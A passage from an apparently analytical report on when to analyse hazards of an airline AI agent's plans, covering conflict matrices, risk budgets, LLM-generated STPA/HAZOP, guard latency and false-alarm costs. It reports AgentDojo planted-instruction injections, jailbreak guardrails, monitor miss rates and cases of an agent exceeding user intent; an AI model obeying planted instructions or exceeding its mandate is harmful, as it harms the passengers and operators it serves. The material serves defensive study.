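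CSB recommended that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, require plant owners to coordinate such jobs. CSB's *Status Change Summary* now lists the recommendation as closed, with the status "Reconsidered/Superseded".

After the Wacker accident, CSB also asked for practical guidance, and CCPS published it in a longer document, *Simultaneous Operations (SIMOPS)*. Planners write a plan for each job and compare it with the schedule for the whole site to find jobs that will overlap in time and place. They look up each overlapping pair in a matrix, where green means the crews may work at the same time, yellow means they may do so with precautions, and red means they may not. A condition such as a thunderstorm can have its own entry, as if it were another job. The best remedy is to reschedule one of the jobs. If that is impossible, the planners look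 for new dangers the combination creates, add safeguards, write a permit for the combined work and name one person to coordinate it. The bulletin also advises keeping all the active permits for one area together, much as HSE does.

The airline could build a similar matrix. Thirty actions make 465 pairs if order doesn't matter, counting an action paired with itself, and a design-time team could colour them all in a few weeks. At run time, a program would compare each new plan with those still open. If plans take ten minutes to finish, about 70 are open at any moment, making 2,415 pairs, most of which involve different flights and different passengers. Two "add a wheelchair" actions on the same flight would be yellow, and the precaution would be to reserve the space before promising it. The matrix works only if the team foresees the conflict and the program tracks which plans are open.

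### Harm that shows only in the total

Plans can cause harm together even when no two of them conflict. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company set a daily limit of $250,000 on money at risk, counting only what it could not recover by cancelling or reselling. When a warning of rising prices reached all the agents, many of them bought at once. Checks on individual orders approved every purchase, but the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, and the amount at risk averaged 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents, it averaged 48 times the same limit.

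Mohammadi proposes a shared account that works like the cumulative credit limits in electronic trading, but counts the loss that would remain from each order after any recovery. A program outside the agents' control adds 52% of each order's value to a running total and rejects any order that would push the total past $250,000. The 52% figure is cautious, because the company loses only 25% on average. None of the 300 runs with this account exceeded the limit. A circuit breaker that halted purchases once observed losses reached the limit did worse, because the agents had already placed the orders by then. With the circuit breaker, the total reached 2.2 times the limit when the loss figures arrived late.

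The shared account let through only 14% of the orders placed during the rush, so it presumably blocked some good ones. It also failed when the charge was wrong. In one test, the event that set off the rush also made recovery harder, so the company got back 25% of its money instead of 75%. The company then exceeded its limit in 59% of runs, while the account still showed a safe balance. A storm could do the same to the airline by causing hundreds of rebookings and filling the other flights and the hotels, which would make each mistake harder to fix.

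Agents are especially likely to act together because they often respond to the same information in the same way. Mohammadi also examined runs from AgentDojo, a public set of tests in which the material an agent reads contains a planted malicious instruction. On average, a planted instruction led to the same outside action in 84% of the runs that shared it, even though the agents had different tasks.

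Small risks add up even when plans have nothing in common. Suppose the evaluator is very good, and each plan it approves has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. If the plans are independent, the chance of at least one harmful event among a day's 10,000 plans is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

The airline would have a 63% chance of harming someone on any given day, with one harmful event a day on average. This could happen without anyone making a bad decision, since most reviewers would approve a plan with a 1 in 10,000 risk if they considered it on its own. To bring the daily chance down to 1%, the airline would need a risk of about one in a million per plan, which would be hard to prove. Testers who see no harm in 30,000 independent trials can be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, but they would need about 3 million harm-free trials to be equally confident that it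 is below one in a million.

If the plans aren't independent, the average number of failures stays the same, but the failures can happen together. A fault that affects every plan on one day in 10,000 also gives each plan a 1 in 10,000 risk. The airline would almost certainly have no failures tomorrow, but on the day the fault occurred, all 10,000 plans would go wrong. The airline might not survive 10,000 mistaken refunds in one day, even though it could probably survive one a day for years.

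Looking at a single plan can also give the wrong impression when one person makes repeated attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which covers tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages, shows that the risk over many attempts depends on how much progress a failure erases. For example, a fraudster might need three approvals in a row to turn another passenger's booking into a voucher for himself, with a 10% chance of getting each one. If every refusal sends him back to the start, he needs about 1,110 attempts on average. If he keeps the approvals he already has, he needs an average of only 30. An evaluator who considers each request separately would see the same 10% risk either way. The airline can make the fraud much harder by restoring the booking to its original state after a refusal, or by locking it after a few, but someone has to consider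 the whole series of requests to see why that is needed.

### Matching hazards to the analysis that can find them

Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, wanted analysts to know which types of hazard they had found and which they had not investigated. For the airline, the division looks roughly like this:

| Type of hazard | Example | Design-time analysis | Per-plan analysis |
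|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action in a foreseeable context | The agent repeats a refund after a time-out | Can find it | Can find it if the evaluator knows about time-outs |
| Missing action | The agent never proposes a refund that the airline owes | Can find it | Misses it if there is no plan to review |
| Facts peculiar to one case | The passenger has a second booking that depends on this one | Can only require a search for linked bookings | Can find it, given access to the records |
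| Harmless steps that combine within one plan | The agent reads a medical note, then sends an email | Can find it if the state records what the agent has read | Can find it if the evaluator sees the whole plan |
| Plans that conflict | Three wheelchairs for two spaces | Can find the type of conflict, but not today's instance | Misses it unless the evaluator sees the other open plans |
| Small risks that add up | 10,000 plans with a 1 in 10,000 risk each | Can find it if the team considers the daily volume | Misses it without a running total |
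| Departure from an approved plan | A crew brings in a heat gun | Can limit what the tools allow | Misses it unless someone checks again during the work |

The table shows which types of hazard each option can find, but the construction figures show that an analysis can still miss hazards it is able to find. The table also doesn't show how common each type is. If most of the airline's harm came from facts peculiar to one passenger, per-plan analysis would prevent more of it than analysis before deployment, despite having more gaps in the table.

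A fair experiment would keep the system and the total effort the same and vary only the timing of the analysis. Researchers could take one airline agent and several thousand recorded requests, some of which led to real incidents, and add planted hazards of every type in the table. People who take no part in the analysis would list the hazards and keep the list secret. The researchers would randomly assign teams of similar experience to groups. Some teams would study the tools and procedures in advance and write limits for a program to apply to plans the teams had never seen. Others would spend the same number of hours reviewing plans as they arrived, using the records available that day. A third group could divide its time between the two. Every team would have to consider both the tools and the whole task, to avoid repeating the problem with the Korean study.

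The researchers would need several teams in each group, because one unusually good team could decide the result. *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* is a precedent for this, as it had separate analysts study the same object in parallel to show how far their findings agreed. The score would have to count both the safe plans each team stopped and the hazardous plans it passed. It should also depend on what happened to the passengers, because a count of faulty plans would leave out refunds that the agent never proposed.

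An unavoidable weakness of planted hazards is that somebody had to think of them, so another expert may well think of them too. The researchers should therefore keep the agent running in a trial after the teams finish, and give extra weight to any incident that was not on the list.

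## Whether an analysis made in seconds can be as deep as one made in weeks

A team with several weeks can trace a double refund back to a payment time-out, while an evaluator with a few seconds can do little more than read the plan and look up the booking. If a language model could do a full STPA or HAZOP on demand, the airline could study each of its 10,000 daily plans as thoroughly as engineers study a new chemical plant. That would remove much of the trade-off between early and late analysis.

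The model would replace a lot of human work. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to a radiotherapy machine that adjusts its beam as the patient moves. It examined 21 control actions, found 108 unsafe control actions and 595 scenarios that could cause them, and estimated that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 person-hours for a similar study. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) reports a workflow that writes about 200 rows of a HAZOP worksheet in 20 minutes. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), the cheapest model tested produced a worksheet for about one cent. Models can produce these worksheets quickly, but there are doubts about their content.

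### How an automated STPA works

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe a tool that divides STPA between a language model and an ordinary program. The user supplies a short description of the system and its control actions, and the tool then works through these steps:

1. The model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure.
2. The program creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control.
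3. The model fills each slot with an unsafe control action or explains why none applies.
4. The program creates a further slot for each unsafe control action, and the model writes a safety constraint in it.
5. Eight automatic checks look for faults such as missing entries, vague words like "adequate", and standards that are not on a reference list. If any errors remain, the tool will not email the report unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the block.

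For the airline agent, the slots would match the 56 headings that an STPA team would work through by hand.

Without a structure to work through, models stop listing hazards early. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) asked four models to list every safety concern in systems described in 100 patents. The models listed about four per system, but the average rose to 111 when a program worked through the combinations of components and unsafe actions.

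The slots prevent a model from skipping a type of unsafe action, but it can still leave a whole controller out of the first step. Tetteh and colleagues ran their tool with models from five vendors on a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. Every action gets four slots regardless of the model, so most of the difference probably comes from how many controllers and actions each model listed at the start.

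Chen and Fleming measured how well models do a similar first step, which was to list the components in each patent. A single query found 66% of them, and 57% of the entries were correct. Merging the answers to four queries raised the share found to 92%, but only 17% of the entries were then correct. After a round of checking by majority vote, the models had 81% of the components, with 74% of the entries correct. In this method, each case combines a sensor, a controller and an actuator (a part that acts on the physical world, such as a valve). If models miss each kind equally often and independently, the share of real combinations they can examine is

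0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 0.53

The program would therefore work carefully through a list that lacked almost half of the real cases.

Allowing only one entry per slot also limits depth. The radiotherapy team's 21 control actions would give 84 slots, but the team wrote 108 unsafe control actions, so at least 24 would not have fitted. The team wrote more because one type of error can be dangerous in several contexts. For instance, a therapist might enter the wrong tracking settings when loading the treatment plan, or unsuitable ones during treatment.

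Tetteh and colleagues' tool also stops at the constraints, omitting the last step of STPA, in which analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. Without that step, even a broad list of 183 unsafe actions can leave their causes unexplained. Hindmarsh and colleagues found it one of the two most time-consuming steps, along with drawing the control structure. It is also the step in which analysts would look for the cause of the airline's double refunds.

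### What a score of 18 out of 21 measures

Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to AI safety-analysis tools in general and derived 29 principles. Twenty-one concern the tool's output, such as making every constraint testable and never inventing a standard. The other eight concern the software around the model, such as logging every call to it. The researchers then had their tool analyse its own description and searched the results for signs of each principle.

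| Pair of models | Principles for the analysis | Principles for the software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

These scores measure how many of the tool's own principles reappear in its output, not how many real hazards it finds in a brake or an infusion pump. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that no practising safety engineers have scored the analyses.

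A program searched the analyses for keywords, which makes the comparison between the pairs less certain. When the researchers gave the weaker pair a description of the same tool that was 263 words longer but added no new components, its score on the software principles rose from 3 to 8. It also scored 6 when they left all the principles out of its instructions. The search has some value, since it found almost no software principles in analyses of a car's brake, where they would make no sense. But because a longer description was enough to remove the difference between the pairs, that difference is weak evidence that one pair analyses systems more deeply than the other.

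### Comparisons with experts' analyses

Lee and colleagues gave four models the same drawing of a chemical process and compared their HAZOP worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four scored above 86% on a measure of similarity to the experts' text, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, so a professional-sounding worksheet could still be mostly invalid. The most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, and even at the 37% rate only about 13 of those would have been valid. The models also relied heavily on procedures, one of the weaker kinds of safeguard.

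The models in that study included GPT-4o, released in 2024, and current models may do much better. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses from real car projects. All 3,000 cases in its collection concern one malfunction, in which the car drives forward or delivers power when it shouldn't. The models had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, then give the three ratings that determine the ISO 26262 safety level.

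Most models named the right people at risk, but none averaged more than 0.20 out of 1 for how well their chain of events matched the experts' account. Wu and colleagues scored the safety level with a measure that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones, and the best model reached 0.261 out of 1. A simple program that used a few facts, such as the difference in speed between two vehicles, scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

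In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing from 40 km/h. The experts judged that most drivers could avoid a collision and assigned level B. The model rated the situation as hard to control, which led to the stricter level D. Overrating a hazard in this way would cost the manufacturer money, but underrating one could get people killed. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning, the share of cases in which the models assigned no safety level although the experts had required one rose from 15% to 41%.

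Other results are more favourable. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report that models completed individual STPA tasks with high accuracy on analyses that engineers had built. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found an early version of ChatGPT unreliable by itself but thought it might outperform human experts if engineers designed the collaboration carefully. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, failed to follow up their own earlier answers. A pipeline that passes each step's output to the next should reduce that problem. At present, the evidence for using models to draft parts of an analysis is much stronger than the evidence for letting them finish one.

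### How far human teams agree

An expert's worksheet also leaves out some hazards. If a second team of experts would have found only some of the hazards it lists, a model that also finds only some of them may be no worse than that team.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two hospital teams that separately analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each step of a process could fail and scores each failure for severity, probability and how easily staff would notice it. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

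Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same method gives a rough figure for coverage here. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the failures, the first team found about

17 ÷ 50 = 34%

of them, and there are about 50 × 50 ÷ 17 ≈ 147 in total. The estimate of coverage is too high if both teams tended to think of the same things, and too low if they described the same failure differently. Process Improvement Institute's HAZOP teams agreed far more closely, probably in part because the comparison covered only major accidents.

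Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with 22 incidents reported in the same hospitals over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were doses that staff had failed to give. This was the most commonly reported failure, but neither team had listed it. A program that included STPA's "not given" category would at least have made somebody consider missed doses, so in this respect a mechanical procedure could have helped two teams of professionals.

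People also disagree about ratings. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 possible failures individually. For half of the failures, scores for severity, frequency or ease of detection differed by more than 5 points on a 10-point scale. The staff settled the scores at a meeting, where they also removed two failures and added four. In SAFARI, two engineers agreed on about 90% of the answers, but they were reviewing analyses that other engineers had already written, which makes agreement easier. Engineers who filled in the same blank forms as the models would provide a fairer baseline.

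Even a single analyst can be inconsistent. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, had analysts repeat their work and found weak to moderate consistency and accuracy for STPA and two other methods. But Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that one of the other two methods became highly valid when they pooled the participants' analyses. Hiring several analysts costs much more than running a language model several times, but in either case pooling works only if the analyses miss different things.

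### When the planner and the analyst miss the same hazard

Suppose the airline's agent overlooks the second traveller in one out of ten bookings for two people. If an evaluator also overlooks her one time in ten, independently of the agent, both miss her in only 1% of those bookings. But if the evaluator is a copy of the same model reading the same records, it may overlook her in the same bookings as the agent, in which case both miss her in 10%.

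Chen and Fleming asked the same models for the same components in up to four different ways, so their results allow a rough test of how independent repeated queries are. If each query independently misses 34% of the components, n queries together should find a share of 1 − 0.34ⁿ.

| Queries | Expected share found | Actual share found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 3 | 96% | 91% |
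| 4 | 99% | 92% |

The second query helped as much as it would if each query missed components independently, but the third and fourth mostly missed the same components as the earlier ones. After four queries the models still lacked 8% of the components, about six times as many as expected. Some of these components may be ambiguous in the patents, in which case no number of queries would resolve them.

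Using a different company's model doesn't always help, because models from different developers can miss the same hazard. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models from different developers on sensor readings. They almost always recognised a single reading above its limit, but all five consistently failed to give a precautionary warning when several readings were high together and each was still within its limit. A majority vote among the five would therefore have produced no warning. These were older models, and a newer one might notice the pattern.

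Tetteh and colleagues' tool can run several models on the same system and show the engineer where their analyses differ. This is more useful than a vote because a hazard that only one model found stays visible. The analyses are hard to compare, though. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. The current version matches entries by the words they share, but it still misses many matches that a comparison by meaning finds.

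People who review a model's draft can pick up its blind spots as well. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that reviewers think within the draft's categories, spend most of their time checking what is already there, and doubt themselves when they notice something the model left out. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the review. Siddique's argument is a theoretical model based on research into automation, and his estimate that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking is not a measurement of safety engineers. His remedy is sensible anyway: people and the model should do their analyses separately, and a lead analyst should merge them afterwards. If people find 70% of the hazards and the model independently finds 50%, together they find

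1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%

If the model finds only hazards that the people also found, the total stays at 70%. The airline could have both people and the model analyze a few dozen plan templates, but not 10,000 plans a day.

Checks that don't rely on a language model are more independent. A theorem prover will reject a plan that breaks a formula, no matter how convincing the plan sounds. A simulator can also reveal consequences that no rule covers. The airline could run each plan on a copy of its booking database and compare every affected passenger's trips before and after, which would show that the second traveller had lost her seat. Liang and Sin also hope to combine their HAZOP workflow with simulations of the chemical process. But a simulator can reveal only the kinds of effect that its builders included.

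### Risk monitors in nuclear power plants

Nuclear plants can estimate risk quickly because engineers have already spent years building a probabilistic model of the whole plant. The model connects failures of pumps, valves and power supplies to the chance of damage to the reactor core. Software called a risk monitor uses it to recalculate the risk whenever maintenance takes equipment out of service.

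Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, either of which can cool the reactor, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. While one pump is under repair, the plant depends on the other, so the chance of having no working pump rises to one in 100. A nine-hour repair raises the average risk over the year by only about 10%, although the risk during those hours is 100 times the usual level.

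In 1997 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described such "spikes" in risk as a gap in its rules. Plants were doing much more maintenance while running, often with several components out of service, and could do so while complying with their licences. Paragraph (a)(4) of the Maintenance Rule, 10 CFR 50.65, now requires operators to assess and manage the increase in risk before maintenance begins. The rule doesn't require a full new analysis for each job, and a risk monitor is one way to comply.

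*Use of Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Configuration Risk Management* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that reads the current status of equipment from the plant's other computer systems and starts a new calculation. With NRC approval, some plants can use the result to justify keeping equipment out of service for longer than their standard limits allow, provided they manage the risk. Advocates of run-time assessment similarly want to let a car follow more closely when the road is dry.

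The airline could build a smaller version. Over several weeks, a team would work out how refunds, cancellations and rebookings can go wrong, which safeguards prevent each failure, and how often those safeguards fail. For each plan, a program would fill in current conditions, such as a slow payment system, only two seats left on the later flight, and the absence of the staff who normally take over difficult cases. It would then recalculate the risk much faster than a new analysis could, because it would only update the original study, which provides the depth. A language model could help the team draft that study, and at run time it could look for facts about a booking that the study doesn't cover.

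This works best when plans resemble each other, as maintenance jobs do. The airline would also need good estimates of how often its safeguards fail, which a new agent can't supply. Nuclear plants don't rely entirely on the calculated number either. The Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, reports that some plants assess certain causes of accidents qualitatively, and that many also check whether enough layers of protection remain. Before a planned shutdown, review boards examine the risk of the whole schedule, and managers must assess and approve any departure from it, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Technologies for Detecting Interactions between Current Plant Configuration States and Component Manipulations*. The airline would need a similar rule for plans its model doesn't cover, because the calculated risk could be misleadingly low.

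## Cost and waiting time when plans come by the thousand

A nuclear plant can justify years of work on a risk model because it reuses the model for every maintenance job. The airline can likewise ask how many plans its agent has to propose before one study of the whole action space costs less than studying each plan separately.

### The break-even point

Let D be the one-off cost of the design-time analysis, d the cost of checking one plan against the resulting rules, and r the cost of a full analysis of one plan. For N plans, analysis in advance costs D + Nd and per-plan analysis costs Nr. Advance analysis is cheaper when D + Nd < Nr, which means

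N > D / (r − d)

If r is no larger than d, the airline never recovers the one-off cost. The formula works in hours or in money. Here are two cases with invented but plausible figures:

| | People do the work | Software does most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Design-time analysis (D) | 600 person-hours | $60,000 |
| Full analysis of one plan (r) | 30 minutes | $0.50 |
| Rule check of one plan (d) | 1 minute | $0.02 |
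| Break-even point | About 1,240 plans | 125,000 plans |
| Time to reach it at 10,000 plans a day | 3 hours | 12.5 days |

When people do the work, the study saves at least as many hours on the first day as it took. But one-minute checks would still take 167 hours a day, enough to occupy 21 people, and half-hour analyses would occupy 625. The airline can't realistically staff either job for every plan, so the case where software does the work is more relevant.

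That case depends heavily on r. If cheaper AI models bring the cost of a full analysis down to 5 cents, the break-even point rises to 2 million plans, or 200 days of work. Lee and colleagues have already used a model to produce a HAZOP worksheet for about one cent, although most of its scenarios were invalid.

The formula also assumes that both methods prevent the same amount of harm. With software, a rule check saves 48 cents per plan compared with a full analysis, or $4,800 a day. One extra $4,800 mistake let through by the rule checks each day would cancel that saving.

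Changes to the agent raise the one-off cost. If the airline has to do the design-time study k times, the break-even point becomes kD/(r − d). Over a year of 3.65 million plans, full analysis of every plan would cost $1,825,000, while one design-time study plus rule checks would cost $133,000. The total would rise to $793,000 with a new study every month and about $3.2 million with one every week. The airline could afford 29 complete studies a year before per-plan analysis became cheaper. If each change affected only a tenth of the agent's actions, and the team could safely limit its new work to those, the airline could afford about 280 changes.

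### Delays from a microsecond to a year

The fastest checks only compare values or look for patterns. Trading hardware tests an order in less than a microsecond, and ReSonAte adds up a car's risk in 0.3 milliseconds. In *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), small checks around an AI agent's calls, including one that searches text for sensitive data, took 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds on average. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a program that checks whether a tool accepts the options in an agent's command added a median of 2.55 milliseconds.

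Some guards add many seconds to each tool call an agent proposes. Anand and colleagues measured the time per proposed call on business operations tasks. With the model Gemma 4, a call took 0.64 seconds without a guard, 2.6 seconds with the guard DynaGuard and 34 seconds with the guard Progent. With the slower model Qwen3.6, a call took 19 seconds without a guard and 65 seconds with DynaGuard. DynaGuard therefore added about 2 seconds with Gemma 4 and 46 with Qwen3.6, so a figure for a guard's delay is of little use without the name of the agent's model. Delays from guards for robots vary as much. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), the slowest guard made the robot's agent take 20 times as long on safe tasks.

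The Danish civil aviation authority, Trafikstyrelsen, tells drone operators in its guide *SORA* to allow 4 to 12 months for approval of an operation that needs its own risk assessment.

| Step | Typical delay | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Limit check in trading hardware | Less than a microsecond | Is this number too large? |
| Simple software check | 0.1 to 3 milliseconds | Does this call match a known pattern or use a valid option? |
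| More elaborate guard on an agent | From under a second to about 45 seconds | Does this call fit the policy or look harmful? |
| Review by a person | About 10 minutes | Is this flagged plan really dangerous? |
| Job safety analysis | About half an hour | What could go wrong at each step of this job? |
| HAZOP | Weeks | Which hazards does this design contain? |
| Full assessment of a new drone operation | Weeks to a year | How risky is this kind of flight, and what evidence of safety does it need? |

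A year is more than 30 trillion times as long as a microsecond. The airline can't freely choose a time within this range, because a question that takes a HAZOP team several weeks can't be answered in a step that takes a millisecond.

Running more computers lets the airline check more plans, but it doesn't shorten the wait for any one of them. If a guard adds 34 seconds to each call, a passenger still waits nearly three minutes longer for a plan with five calls.

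When people do the checking, the queue may take longer than the review. Suppose plans reach one reviewer at random and review times vary widely. The simplest model in queueing theory then gives

average wait before review = average review time × b / (1 − b)

where b is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With ten-minute reviews, a reviewer who is busy half the time keeps a plan waiting for ten minutes on average, and one who is busy 90% of the time keeps it waiting for 90 minutes. An airline that gives its reviewers no spare time to save on wages will therefore make its passengers wait. At Trafikstyrelsen, about three weeks pass before a case officer even contacts the applicant, and the work often stops again while applicants make corrections.

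### What false alarms cost

A check may cost 2 cents, but a false alarm can take ten minutes of somebody's time. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a guard called TAS that gives each task a risk budget. Before each step, TAS estimates the worst likely outcomes and rejects the step if they would exceed the remaining budget. Pan and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, TAS flagged 36.7% of benign cases and missed 3.9% of risky ones, both the lowest rates among the seven set-ups they compared.

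Suppose 10 of the airline's 10,000 daily plans are hazardous. At these rates, the guard would raise about 3,660 false alarms and catch 9 or 10 of the hazardous plans. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take more than 600 hours a day. At $30 an hour, they would cost the airline about $18,000 a day, compared with $200 for 10,000 checks at two cents each. Only one alarm in about 380 would be real, so a reviewer who handled 48 a day would see a hazardous plan about once every eight working days.

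However, the 36.7% probably includes more than false alarms. Pan and colleagues also give a rate of 43.3% for the agent with no added defence, which has no guard to raise alarms. For all seven set-ups, the figure equals 100% minus the share of tasks the agent completed, so it includes tasks that GPT-4o failed by itself. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses a better measure, counting how often a guard interrupts actions that match the user's request.

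GPT-4o is also an old model. With the newer GPT-5.2, the agent completed 76.4% of tasks under TAS and 76.9% without it. If false alarms caused the whole difference, they would stop about 50 of the airline's plans a day instead of 3,660.

Anthropic has measured false alarms on real work. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve most commands, and many did so without reading them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement in which a second AI model judges the commands in two stages. The first stage quickly answers yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags a command, a slower second stage reasons about it before deciding.

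Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Applied to the airline's plans, with ten minutes of review for every alarm, the rates give:

| Check | False alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms a day | Hazardous plans caught, out of 10 | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAS with GPT-4o, as reported | 36.7% | 3.9% | 3,660 | 9.6 | 612 |
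| Claude Code, fast stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 849 | 9.3 | 143 |
| Claude Code, both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 40 | 8.3 | 8 |

Each day, the slower stage saves the airline 135 hours of review, worth about $4,000, but lets through about one more hazardous plan. If an average hazardous plan does more than $4,000 of damage, the airline should have people review everything the fast stage flags, provided those reviewers recognise the real hazards. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the slower stage had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

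These rates are for single tool calls. If each of the airline's plans had five calls and the errors were independent, the two stages would wrongly flag 2% of safe plans, or about 200 a day. The miss rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true figure could easily be from 9% to 30%.

People may also miss the real hazards among the alarms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the AI classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the product, and testers in a practice project had less to lose than people working on their own code. Airline staff who spent ten minutes on each plan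 would surely do better. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason to limit false alarms.

Ordinary users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command, but they reject 39% of the plans it shows them. People may examine a whole plan more carefully than a single step. A plan may also give them more to disagree with, since they can reject one for reasons unrelated to safety.

False alarms change the break-even point as well. If a is the false alarm rate and h the cost of handling one alarm, the full cost of a check is roughly

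d + a × h

If reviewing a flagged plan costs $5, a two-cent check that wrongly flags 0.4% of plans costs an average of 4 cents per plan, including reviews. If it wrongly flags more than 9.6%, it costs more than the 50-cent full analysis, assuming the full analysis raises no false alarms.

The airline can also lower h. Claude Code returns a blocked command to the agent with the reason, so after a false alarm the agent usually just has to try again. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This works if the agent can find another way, but the weaker agents that Sah and colleagues tested usually couldn't.

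A guard that wrongly flags plans can leave safe tasks unfinished. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, a robot's agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks without a guard and 45.2% with a guard that wrongly flagged 26.8% of its plans. Showing the guard a picture of the scene cut the false alarms to 18.1% and raised completion to 50.7%, but the researchers think the picture also makes it easier for attacks to get through.

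### Sending only unfamiliar plans for full analysis

The airline can give a plan a rule check if it fits a template that people have already analysed, and a full analysis if it doesn't. If p is the share of novel plans, the average running cost is

(1 − p) × d + p × r

plus the cost of analysing the templates in the first place. Using the software costs above, and half an hour per novel plan if people do the full analyses instead, a day's work comes to:

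| Share of novel plans | Daily cost with software | Daily hours if people analyse the novel plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $248 | 50 |
| 5% | $440 | 250 |
| 10% | $680 | 500 |
| 50% | $2,600 | 2,500 |

When 10% of plans are novel, they account for about three-quarters of the software cost. The best way to save money is therefore to reduce their number; making the rule check cheaper would help much less. The break-even formula also shows when a new template is worth having. If a template costs $3,000 to analyse and saves 48 cents per use, the airline has to use it 6,250 times to break even, which takes about two months if it fits 1% of plans.

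An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a router of this kind before Claude Code offered one. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that a small AI model approved the 90% of the agent's actions that were routine and sent sensitive ones to a person. Claude Code first allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches. It then allows edits within the user's project and sends everything else to the classifier.

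The router can also misclassify plans. If 1,000 of the airline's plans are novel each day and the router labels 2% of them routine, 20 plans a day get a rule check written for a different situation. To reduce this risk, the airline can define each template by facts a program can verify, such as one passenger, no flown flights and a refund to the original card, and treat any plan that fails one of these tests as novel.

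### How drone regulators divide the work

European drone rules have used this kind of routing for years. Low-risk flights in the "open" category need no approval. Transport Malta's *Specific Category Operations* describes three main routes for riskier flights, which fall in the "specific" category. If the operation matches a standard scenario, the operator only submits a declaration. If it fits a predefined risk assessment, the operator applies with an operations manual and a completed table. For any other operation, the operator must do a full assessment, usually with SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment).

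SORA has ten steps. The operator describes the operation, then rates the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size, the energy of a crash and the number of people below. Using a parachute or flying at a quieter time can lower this rating. The operator also rates the risk of hitting other aircraft. The two ratings together give a level from 1 to 6, which determines how much evidence the operator needs for 24 safety objectives. At low levels, a declaration or the operator's own tests may be enough, while at the highest, an independent body has to verify the procedures.

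The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the same method to write its standard scenarios and predefined assessments. The purpose, according to guidance from Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, is "to avoid repetitive individual approvals". Experts therefore analyse each standard scenario once, as a template for everyone.

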